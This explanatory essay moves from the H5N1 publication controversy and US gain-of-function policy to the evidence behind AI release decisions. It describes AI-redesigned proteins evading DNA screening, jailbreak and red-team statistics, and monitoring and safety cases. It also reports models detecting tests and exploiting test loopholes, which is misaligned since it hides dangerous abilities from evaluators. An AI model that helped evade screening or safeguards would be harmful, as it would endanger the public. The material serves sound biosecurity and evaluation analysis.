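Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered an H5N1 virus and let it adapt in ferrets until it passed between them through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin built a hybrid virus from the gene for one H5N1 surface protein and the remaining genes of an H1N1 virus, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. The hybrid also spread between ferrets but did not kill any. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

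The board reviewed both papers that autumn. In December it advised the journals to publish the general findings but leave out details that would let someone recreate the viruses. It wanted to warn health officials that H5N1 could cause a pandemic, but not to give an attacker the instructions. In January 2012, leading influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, but the pause lasted a year.

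On March 29 and 30 the board met again in private and changed its advice. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

### What changed in three months

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the standard the board used in March. Members favored open publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a "significant and near-term risk", or unless the danger was so great that no benefit could justify it. The burden of proof therefore fell on those who wanted to restrict a paper. "Near-term" is an odd test because publication can't be reversed, and making a virus from a published sequence becomes cheaper and easier over time. Attackers might be able to use a paper ten years later even if it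 wouldn't help them this year.

| New since December | Effect on the decision | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Revised manuscripts | Most members thought the danger was smaller | Yes, after publication |
| Unpublished data on the virus in the field | The benefit to disease surveillance looked larger | Not at the time |
| A classified security briefing | Not public | No |
| A February meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) | The authors clarified their results there and then revised their papers | Partly, through the WHO's report |
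| Still no way to share details with selected scientists | The December compromise looked impractical | Yes |

The main factual dispute was over how deadly Fouchier's virus was. Early accounts had suggested it was both airborne and lethal. According to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*, the revised paper made clear that the airborne viruses had not been lethal to the ferrets. Twelve NSABB members concluded that neither paper described a virus that was both highly dangerous and airborne.

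The other six read the same manuscript and concluded that the modified virus seemed as harmful as the H5N1 strain it came from. They also doubted the benefits, because natural viruses might evolve in other ways, and watching for Fouchier's mutations could distract health officials from more important ones. Even if those mutations appeared, existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. The six accepted Kawaoka's paper because his group had used less dangerous strains.

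Ferret experiments could not settle the matter, because a small sample cannot rule out a high death rate. If ten ferrets catch a virus and all survive, the true death rate in ferrets could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. A human pandemic with a tenth of that death rate would be catastrophic. The board had also not said in advance what finding would change its advice, a weakness it shared with the process that exempted K-12.

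The lack of a way to share the details privately may have mattered as much as anything the board learned about the virus. Suppose full publication brings 10 units of benefit and 6 of expected harm, a net gain of 4. If the journals print only the conclusions and vetted scientists get the rest, the benefit falls to 9 and the expected harm to 1, a net gain of 8. But if nobody can arrange the sharing, the shortened papers bring only 3 units of benefit and still 1 of expected harm, a net gain of 2. Full publication is then the better choice, even though the estimated danger is the same.

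Export law was one obstacle to private sharing. The US generally exempts basic research from export controls if the researchers intend to publish it openly, but limiting who may read the results can remove that exemption. Both sides of the board called a sharing mechanism critical, and the majority urged the government to build one quickly because papers too dangerous to publish would probably arrive soon.

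The board also worried about offending other countries. Countries where H5N1 circulates supply much of the information needed to track it, and they might have been less willing to help if the US seemed to be withholding useful findings. Most participants at the WHO meeting had favored full publication after a delay. The board's March vote brought it into agreement with the WHO, according to MDedge.

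### An objection from inside the board

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota and a member of the board, voted for Kawaoka's paper and against Fouchier's. On April 12 he sent a six-page letter to Amy Patterson, NIH's associate director for science policy. He wrote that the agenda and speakers for the March meeting were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", according to Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. The letter reached *Science* and *Nature* the next day, though Osterholm said he had not leaked it.

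Patterson denied on April 25 that NIH had planned the meeting to reach a particular result, according to KFF Health News' *NIH Responds To Criticism Over Handling Of Controversial Bird Flu Studies* (2012). CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that she answered Osterholm point by point, attributing some of his claims to misunderstandings and pointing out that he had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance. CIDRAP is the news service of the center Osterholm heads, but it gave NIH's side at length.

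The agenda may still have been unbalanced, even though Osterholm said nothing about the draft. The board heard from security experts as well as influenza researchers, public health officials, journal editors and the authors. But the authors and editors had an interest in publication, and NIH, which organized the meeting, had paid for both studies. NIH could have let members inclined to oppose publication choose some of the speakers. If four members had changed their votes, the majority would have been against Fouchier's paper, but nobody can know whether a different agenda would have changed them.

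### Who could have stopped the papers

The board's recommendations went to the NIH director and the secretary of health and human services, who then consulted the rest of the government (NSABB press statement, 2012). On April 20 the director, Francis Collins, announced that he and Secretary Kathleen Sebelius agreed with the board (Akst, *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t*).

Even Collins and Sebelius could do little more than ask the journals to cooperate. Under a 1985 US policy, the government classifies the results of federally funded basic research when it needs to control them, and otherwise leaves them unrestricted as far as possible. NIH could have put conditions on the grants before the experiments began, or threatened to withhold later funding. It had much less power over a finished manuscript, especially one from a laboratory in the Netherlands.

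The journals could therefore have published in December against the board's advice. They waited, but the editor of *Science* said the journal would cut the details only if the government had a plan for getting them to scientists who needed them. After the March vote, *Nature*'s editor said the journal would publish Kawaoka's paper as soon as possible, subject to any remaining legal issues, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

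The Dutch government had a stronger power than any of the Americans involved. It treated sending Fouchier's manuscript to a US journal as an export of sensitive technology, which required a license under EU rules. Fouchier argued that the rules exempt basic research but applied under protest, and the government granted the license in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. A Dutch court upheld the license requirement in 2013. An appeal court set that ruling aside two years later without deciding whether the research was exempt.

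The US Commerce Department used the same kind of power against Anthropic in June 2026, and lawyers again doubted that it applied. Export licensing gives officials a real veto. But lawmakers designed export controls to keep goods and know-how from particular foreigners, and the controls provide no standard for deciding whether everyone should be able to read a paper.

### The 1918 virus and horsepox

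The board had faced a similar decision in its first year. In 2005 government scientists in Atlanta rebuilt the influenza virus that killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, using gene sequences other researchers had recovered from victims' tissue. *Science* had already accepted the paper when the health secretary asked the board to look at it. The members weighed the scientific benefits against the risk of misuse, voted unanimously for publication, and asked the authors to explain the work's safety precautions and value to public health. Donald Kennedy, then the editor of *Science*, wrote afterwards that he would have published the paper even if the board had voted against it. So the journal made the final decision, and the board's review served mainly as a second opinion.

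No government board reviewed the horsepox paper. Researchers at the University of Alberta made horsepox, an extinct relative of the smallpox virus, from mail-order DNA that cost about $100,000. Horsepox is not known to be a serious danger to people, but the work suggested that someone could make smallpox in a similar way. An American company that wanted to develop a vaccine paid for the work, so the US rules on federally funded research did not apply. *PLOS ONE* published the paper in January 2018, after its own dual-use research committee decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

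*Science* and *Nature Communications* had turned the paper down earlier. When each journal decides for itself, the most permissive one determines what becomes public. If five journals each have a 70% chance of refusing a paper, and they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is about 17% (0.7<sup>5</sup>), so such a paper will probably appear even though a typical editor would reject it. Open AI models pose the same problem, since one willing developer is enough to make a capability public.

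### From papers to experiments

By the time a manuscript reaches a journal, the dangerous virus already exists, and colleagues have often heard about it. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011, before the board gave any advice. The board argued in March 2012 that someone should identify such risks early in the research, well before anyone writes a paper. US policy has since focused on which experiments the government funds.

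| Date | What the government did | Effect on control | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Told agencies to check funded research on 15 dangerous agents and toxins | Tighter | The H5N1 papers |
| October 2014 | Paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Tighter | Accidents at federal laboratories that summer |
| December 2017 | Ended the pause and began reviewing projects one by one | Looser than the pause, tighter than before it | The end of a three-year policy review |
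| May 2024 | Adopted a broader policy, due to take effect a year later | Tighter | Covid-19 and US-funded research in Wuhan |
| May 2025 | Suspended funding by executive order and called for a new policy | Tighter | The same concerns, under a new president |
| July 2026 | Banned funding for seven kinds of experiment | Tighter | The 2025 order |

The National Academies' *Appendix B* (2013) dates the first of these policies to March 29, 2012, the day the board began its second H5N1 meeting. In September 2014 the government extended the policy to universities, which had to set up their own review committees. The pause that October covered gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism a new or stronger trait. Most such research is harmless, so the board later proposed the narrower term "gain-of-function research of concern" for work that could produce a pandemic virus.

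The 2017 framework let this research resume if a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had reviewed it. The department did not say who sat on the panel or how members applied the criteria. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found it unclear how the department reviewed and approved proposals. Some NSABB members had similar complaints, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, a report by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of this research.

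GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that NIH had referred only four projects to the panel by July 2025. Researchers changed three to make them acceptable, and the department did not fund the fourth. Such a small number could mean that very few scientists want to do this work, or that NIH missed projects it should have referred. Outsiders can't tell which, because the department does not publish how many proposals its agencies screened or rejected for safety reasons. Officials at two agencies told GAO they would support publishing these totals. Food and Drug Administration officials said they did not publish this information because nobody required them to.

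The 2024 policy covered more experiments than the 2017 framework but fewer than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists, according to UNMC's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*. On May 5, 2025, one day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order to replace it. NIH then stopped supporting dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern or countries with poor oversight, and suspended its support for all other such research. The order gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took more than 14 months. In September 2025, Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky virus research.

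Drift can tighten rules as well as loosen them. The recombinant DNA rules became looser, but these rules mostly became stricter, even though the evidence did not become much clearer. None of the literature that the GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely come from this kind of research. Seven of the eight experts it interviewed could not name one, while the eighth considered it proven beyond reasonable doubt that the research had caused Covid-19. The experts split evenly on whether the research had helped produce vaccines and treatments. The public also became much more afraid of laboratory accidents after 2020, which is a reason to look harder at the risk but doesn't show that the risk had grown.

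### The rules in late 2026

The United States Government (2026) adopted its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* on July 20. Researchers who want federal money must now check each life sciences proposal against seven outcomes, such as making an organism more harmful, easier to spread or resistant to treatment, and sign a statement of what they found. If the work might lead to one of these outcomes, they and a committee at their institution must weigh its risks and benefits. If an agency wants to fund such a project, a new review body examines it and makes a recommendation, within 90 days if possible, but the agency decides whether to fund it.

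The review body can approve a project only if it is satisfied that the work is not dangerous gain-of-function research, so the burden of proof falls on the researchers. Researchers who fail to recognize and report such work can lose their funding and be barred from new life sciences grants for up to five years, while reporting too much only delays the work. The body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers report no concern.

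The policy improves on the 2017 framework's transparency by requiring the review body to name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. Officials call it an "independent third-party" body, but the funding agencies set it up and government officials sit on it, so it is independent of any one grant program but not of the government.

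The standard of evidence is less satisfactory. A project needs review if experts would expect one of the seven outcomes with "non-trivial likelihood", but not if they think the outcome is highly unlikely. The standard depends on how likely the harm is, but not on how large it would be. Suppose an experiment has a benefit of 10 units and a 0.1% chance of creating a virus that would do 100,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 100 units, ten times the benefit, yet experts could call the outcome highly unlikely and let the project skip review.

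It is unclear whether a large benefit can get a dangerous project funded under ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The policy bans funding for experiments in the dangerous category, but a footnote asks reviewers to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. The government promises "a single, clear standard" in the policy. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks its application could "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology (2026) objects that the policy's broad categories would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

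About half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The same article notes that the ban covers rebuilding the 1918 virus, so a scientist could no longer get federal money for an experiment whose publication the NSABB unanimously supported in 2005.

Under the new policy, publication review is mostly voluntary. Officials suggest that journals consider reviewing some manuscripts more strictly, but don't require it. A grant can require researchers to warn a publisher before they submit a paper. The policy still largely excludes work done without federal money, although institutions that receive federal life sciences funds must report any such privately funded research each year. Another privately sponsored horsepox project at a foreign university could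 still go ahead.

Agencies had until November 17 to issue detailed guidance, though another passage of the policy gives them until January. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still showed no NIH guidance in late November. NIH has kept research it flagged in 2025 on hold until its rules are ready, so the pause has lasted about a year and a half, and few scientists can yet use the policy replacing it.

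### Sharing dangerous data with selected people

The 2026 policy does not prohibit research done entirely on computers unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. AI has made this exemption for computer research more important, because software can now design proteins that nobody has made before. Companies that make DNA to order are well placed to stop a dangerous design. Their screening software compares each order with known toxins and disease organisms.

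Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested that software in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a *Science* paper led by Microsoft researchers. They used openly available AI tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern, changing the sequences while trying to preserve the structures. They then ran more than 70,000 redesigned versions through four screening programs, which missed many of them. The researchers never made any of the proteins, so they did not know how many would work.

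The researchers told the screening developers about the weakness well before publishing, so that they could update their programs. The updated programs caught an average of about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Security researchers handle software flaws in the same way. The H5N1 researchers could not do this, because nobody could have protected the world's population against a new flu virus in a few months.

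The problem the NSABB had raised in 2012 remained. Other scientists needed the sequences and code to check the results and improve screening, but an attacker could use them to find designs that screening still missed. *Science* agreed to publish the paper without the most sensitive material. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, holds that material and sorts it into tiers by how dangerous it is.

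Applicants for access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. Biosecurity experts review the requests, and successful applicants sign an agreement that limits how they use and share the data. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the service running. The arrangement also provides for making material public when it is no longer dangerous, and for passing it to another trusted organization if IBBIS closes.

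So a company, a journal and a nonprofit built the sharing mechanism that the board had asked the government to build. This was easier than it would have been for H5N1, because fairly few people work on DNA screening, whereas health officials and influenza laboratories in many countries might have asked for Fouchier's details. IBBIS has an interest in the outcome, since it develops screening software and one of its staff helped write the paper. That gives it a reason to want better screening, but it could also affect which competing developers get the data. Letting rejected applicants appeal to an outside body would reduce that risk.

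Private data sharing works only if DNA companies use the improved software. In November 2026 NIH told federally funded researchers that, from July 2027, they must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the national screening policy. The rule for benchtop machines that make DNA starts in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that customers without federal funding can still buy elsewhere, and NTI wants Congress to cover them too. Until Congress does, IBBIS will have to consider suppliers with poor screening, as well as those with the latest updates, when it decides whether a tier of data is safe to make public.

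## What evidence AI release decisions rest on

Nobody can read an AI model the way the biosecurity board's members could read a whole manuscript before voting on it, so a decision body has to infer from tests what the model can do and what users could get out of it. Developers use such tests to argue for release on the grounds that the model can't do the harmful thing, or that even if it can, safeguards will stop users from getting it to.

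### Two arguments and how they fit together

To show that a model can't do something, testers have to try to make it succeed without its safeguards and, as MIRI recommended, with every feasible enhancement. If the model still fails, the result supports release at every level of access, because there is no dangerous ability for anyone to steal or unlock. But the result doesn't apply to the next model, and someone may later find a way to make this one succeed.

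The safeguards argument needs evidence from test attacks on the finished product, including its classifiers, account checks and monitoring. It can justify releasing a model that everyone agrees is dangerous, but only while the developer runs it, because users can remove the safeguards once the weights are public.

A safety case can combine two arguments, that the model lacks a dangerous capability and that its safeguards would prevent misuse, so that the conclusion can still hold if one of them is wrong. Suppose assessors estimate a 10% chance that a model could seriously help someone make a weapon, and a 5% chance that a determined user would get past the safeguards. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.5%. But a single mistake can defeat both arguments. If there is a 2% chance that the testers misjudged both the model and the safeguards because they are much less skilled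 than real attackers, the combined risk is at least 2%. A good safety case therefore identifies the assumptions that its arguments share.

When the danger is a model acting against its developer's wishes, the developer can also argue that the model would not try. Anthropic uses all three arguments in its August risk report. The first claim is about the models' abilities, the next three are about their inclinations, and the fifth and sixth are about whether monitoring and other barriers would prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic considers severe, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere "very unlikely", but thinks its barriers are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Its case therefore depends more on the absence of this misalignment than on the barriers.

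### Why a low test score can mislead

Capability tests are the cheapest kind of evidence. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models three biology tasks to do on a computer. The models had to design DNA fragments that fit together, disguise a DNA order so that screening software would miss it, and program a laboratory robot to assemble DNA.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every version of the disguise task. If testers score a refusal as a failure, a capable model looks incapable. Refusals are evidence about a model's safeguards, so testers should not use them to judge its ability.

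A model may also score badly because of how the testers set up the task. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did better with a real robot than in the simulated version of the test. In the simulation, it did not always check its own work, although it had the software to do so. In the laboratory, a person ran the model's code and showed it any error messages, and the model fixed the errors and assembled the DNA correctly in all three experiments. An attacker could easily give a model the same help.

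Models sometimes detect that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this and the exploitation of loopholes in tests have become more common, and they warn that dangerous abilities could be missed before release.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got perfect scores in all ten of their runs on the robot task, on which human experts averaged 20%. A perfect score shows that a model has the ability the test measures, but the test can no longer distinguish a slightly better model from a far better one. Testers then need a harder task, and they can compare new models with old ones only by running it on both.

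### What uplift studies have found

An uplift study measures how much a model improves people's performance on a hazardous or related task. It compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as web search, so it comes closer to measuring marginal risk than a capability test does.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such study in a real laboratory. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. A randomly chosen half could use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The rest could use only the web. The tasks modeled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main measure was how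 many people completed three of them: growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied 57 novices who worked only on computers. The novices answered hard biology questions or wrote code, spending up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

| Measure | With AI | Without AI | Estimated effect of AI (95% interval) |
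|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: all three main tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | Success rate multiplied by 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Laboratory: growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | Success rate multiplied by 1.25, just short of statistical significance |
| Laboratory: a typical task, from pooled results | – | – | Success rate multiplied by 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Computer: eight sets of tasks | Over 17% | About 5% | Odds of a correct answer multiplied by 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

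The two groups of novices used models of about the same generation, so the models probably don't explain the difference. A computer task ends with an answer, which a model can often supply. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices they were helping. In the laboratory, people also had to keep cells uncontaminated and judge by eye whether they were healthy. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals for the joining task, and a novice had little chance of noticing the errors.

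The computer study also has weaknesses. Ten people did all of the written and multiple-choice tasks, some participants had experience prompting or testing models, and a few found test questions online. Its result is still strong evidence that AI gives novices knowledge they would otherwise lack, but weaker evidence that they could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

The laboratory trial had too few successes to rule out a benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but only nine of the 153 people completed all three tasks. As a result, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Other results suggested that AI helped. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers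 tracked.

A decision body that wants evidence of safety should therefore ask how large an effect a study can rule out. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends equivalence tests, in which researchers set a limit in advance and call an effect acceptably small only if the data exclude anything larger. The paper gives a fivefold improvement as an example of a worrying effect. The laboratory trial's main result would pass with that limit, because its interval ends at 2.62, but would fail if the limit were a twofold improvement. The paper also recommends studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest dangerous effect, because missing a danger is worse than a false alarm.

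Even a precise ratio isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. Suppose novices without AI have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. A model that multiplies this by 1.42 adds 0.42 percentage points, which is over four times the 0.1% limit from the earlier example. If the starting chance is 0.01%, the same model adds only 0.0042 points, well under the limit. Uplift studies can't estimate that starting chance, though intelligence agencies may be able to.

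Researchers also can't ask volunteers to make a weapon. They have to use a stand-in and argue that the result applies to real weapons, like the scientists who chose polyoma because it does not harm people. The laboratory trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and its participants did each step separately. A real attempt would be harder in those ways, but an attacker might also be more skilled than the participants or have more than eight weeks.

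Companies also run uplift studies, but Vaccaro and colleagues criticize published ones for small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods. Amodei wrote in an October reply that Anthropic has strong biological safeguards partly because of "concerning results in bio uplift trials", as quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). If those trials used newer models or more skilled participants, their results could be consistent with the laboratory study. Outsiders would need to see the trials' methods and uncertainty intervals to judge whether they are.

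### What a failed attack shows

Developers test safeguards by paying people to attack them or by running automated attacks. A failed attack shows only that those attackers, with that much time and those methods, did not get through that version. A single successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, but it doesn't show how much harm would follow. Officials at first described the jailbreak behind the June order to Anthropic only verbally. It got past a filter but apparently gave attackers nothing new.

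There is also a statistical limit to what clean results can prove. If each attack has the same chance *f* of succeeding, independently of the others, the probability that *n* attacks all fail is

(1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−*fn*</sup>.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *f* at which this probability falls to 5%. That happens when *fn* is about 3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. If every attack fails, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10% after 30 attacks, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000, the same number as for harmless releases in the earlier example. If one of the 3,000 attacks succeeds, the bound rises to about 0.16%.

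Even if each attempt to get past a filter has at most a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker can keep trying. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the developer closes the account after ten blocked attempts, the chance drops to 1%, as long as the attacker can't open another account. Detecting repeated attempts can therefore matter as much as improving the filter, and identity checks make it harder to open another account.

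Real attackers break the assumptions behind this calculation because they study what the filter blocked, change their approach and share what works, rather than picking requests at random. A filter can stop 3,000 known attacks and then fail almost every time against a new one. Many test prompts are also variations on the same idea. If a developer tries 30 techniques with 100 wordings each, and the technique alone determines whether an attack works, the 3,000 results amount to only 30 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 10% rather than 0.1%, and it holds only if future attackers draw from the same pool of techniques.

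A decision body learns more about a model's safeguards from the skill and effort of the people attacking them than from the number of blocked prompts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That result is much stronger evidence if experts spent months looking for one than if they spent a weekend. Developers should report how many people attacked the model, how long they had, what they knew about the safeguards, and whether they could keep adapting after each failure.

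Safeguards also change after release. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because the filter was stopping too many harmless requests. Anthropic kept blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Experience with real users can be good evidence that a filter is too strict. But attacks that failed against the old filter do not show that the looser one is strong enough, so testers have to repeat them.

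### What METR accepted and rejected

Outside reviewers have examined parts of Anthropic's evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August safety case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

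They were much more critical of how Anthropic reached its conclusion. They called the report "far from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The agreement therefore offers little reassurance about future models, because the protection that limited capability provides will shrink as Anthropic makes its models more capable.

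The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during the company's review.

METR had more access for a second set of reviews, on how much AI is speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said in an earlier report that this kind of risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that conclusion inadequately supported.

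METR's evaluators had greater access, but the published version of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic removed this evidence on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing. A public agency with the right to see the full version could check METR's reasoning without revealing the details to Anthropic's competitors.

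Better access would not solve everything. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues that companies don't yet make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A good result on an alignment test may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on such tests. Reviewers can still find gaps in a company's argument, as METR did, but they may have no better test to offer.

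### The biology decision on Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns a model's ability to replace rare experts. It had judged the same of Mythos 5.1 in September, with "some uncertainty".

Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which people used the model on difficult research problems for up to 16 hours. One scenario involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and another involved rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from the system card. No team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model reviewed literature and analyzed data well, but it often cited work of little relevance and overestimated how new its ideas were, which are serious faults in a substitute for a rare expert.

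Other results were less reassuring. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had launched less than two months earlier, was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Both results are weaker evidence than a measured comparison with teams working without it. In the laboratory trial, faith in AI grew among participants who did not have it and fell among those who did, so people's impressions of how much a model helps can be unreliable.

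Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but asks what number would have changed it. Without such a number, a series of small increases could take models past the danger point without any single result looking alarming. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would give advance warning if someone found a way around the models' typical faults. Anthropic could meet the first objection by publishing a limit before it tests the next model, such as a feasibility score that would count as crossing the threshold unless the company could explain why not. The second objection is harder because it concerns ways of using a model that the testers have not thought of.

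### Evidence for each step of access

The evidence a decision body needs depends on who will get the model and what the developer can still control.

| Step | What has to be true | Evidence that could support it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Thieves can't take the model, and it won't misuse its access | Attempted break-ins, tests of whether monitors catch bad behavior | Low scores on tests of misuse by customers |
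| Trusted access | Approved users are who they claim to be and keep the model secure | Identity and security checks, usage records, a rehearsed shutdown | Proof that these users benefit |
| Public access with safeguards | The model can't give serious help, or determined attackers can't get it | Long attacks by skilled people on the final version, an uplift study with a limit set in advance | Thousands of similar blocked prompts |
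| Open weights | The model can't give serious help even after retraining, or adds little to what other open models offer | Attempts to retrain it for harm, comparisons with existing open models | Any test of safeguards that users can remove |

Trusted access produces useful evidence about a model's benefits and how often its filters block legitimate work. It provides much less evidence about attackers, because the developer has tried to keep them out. Six months without incident at hospitals and banks is a poor guide to what will happen when anyone can open an account. Before releasing the model to the public, the developer needs testers who try to misuse it.

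By these standards, current evidence can support giving trusted users access to a dangerous model if their own security is good. It can support public access if skilled attackers have failed to bypass the safeguards and the developer can respond quickly when one succeeds. It is rarely good enough to support publishing the weights of a frontier model with no comparable open model, because the weights can't be recalled if the model turns out to have an ability it was thought to lack.

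Much of the evidence also arrives late. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it the following February. By December 2026, the newest models their participants had used were more than 15 months old. METR published its reviews of Anthropic's July models 14 and 16 weeks after the date they covered, and by then Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A laboratory trial of every new model would delay each release by months, so decision bodies will often have to extrapolate from trials of older models.

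Vaccaro and colleagues propose using a statistical model to decide when a new human study is needed. Researchers would use past studies to estimate how changes in benchmark scores relate to changes in uplift, then predict a new AI model's uplift from its scores. If the prediction passed a preset limit, they would run a new study. This would be quick, but it depends on benchmarks that track real ability. Once AI models get perfect scores, the predicted uplift stops rising even if the danger keeps growing. The laboratory trial also suggests that high benchmark scores can overstate how much a model helps a novice with lab work, and that gap could close quickly if models get better at guiding people through practical tasks. A decision body could account for these problems by giving each uplift result an expiry date and requiring a new study whenever a model is far more capable than those in the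 last trial.

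## How an international AI laboratory could decide on release

A laboratory run by several states would have to judge the same imperfect evidence as a company or a national agency. Its members would also have to agree on what that evidence means, and some would gain more from a release than others. No such laboratory controls a frontier model yet, but seven European countries are setting one up.

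Seven European countries launched the European Future AI Lab (EFAI) in Paris in early December 2026. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026), the nonprofit project combines public computing time with €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and a planned start in the second quarter of 2027. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes an older project with a different purpose, the International Computing and AI Network, as a decentralized network for sharing computing power, data and talent.

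EFAI's founders therefore have time to agree on release rules before they have a dangerous model. Most designs for a shared laboratory borrow from one of two older organizations, CERN or Intelsat.

### CERN and Intelsat

CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its 1953 convention gives each member state one vote in the governing council and requires the laboratory's results to be "published or otherwise made generally available". That rule suits particle physics, where a published measurement helps other scientists and threatens nobody. A laboratory that trained a model to find software flaws could not safely follow the rule, because the model would be one of the results it had to make available. An AI laboratory modelled on CERN would therefore need a different publication rule.

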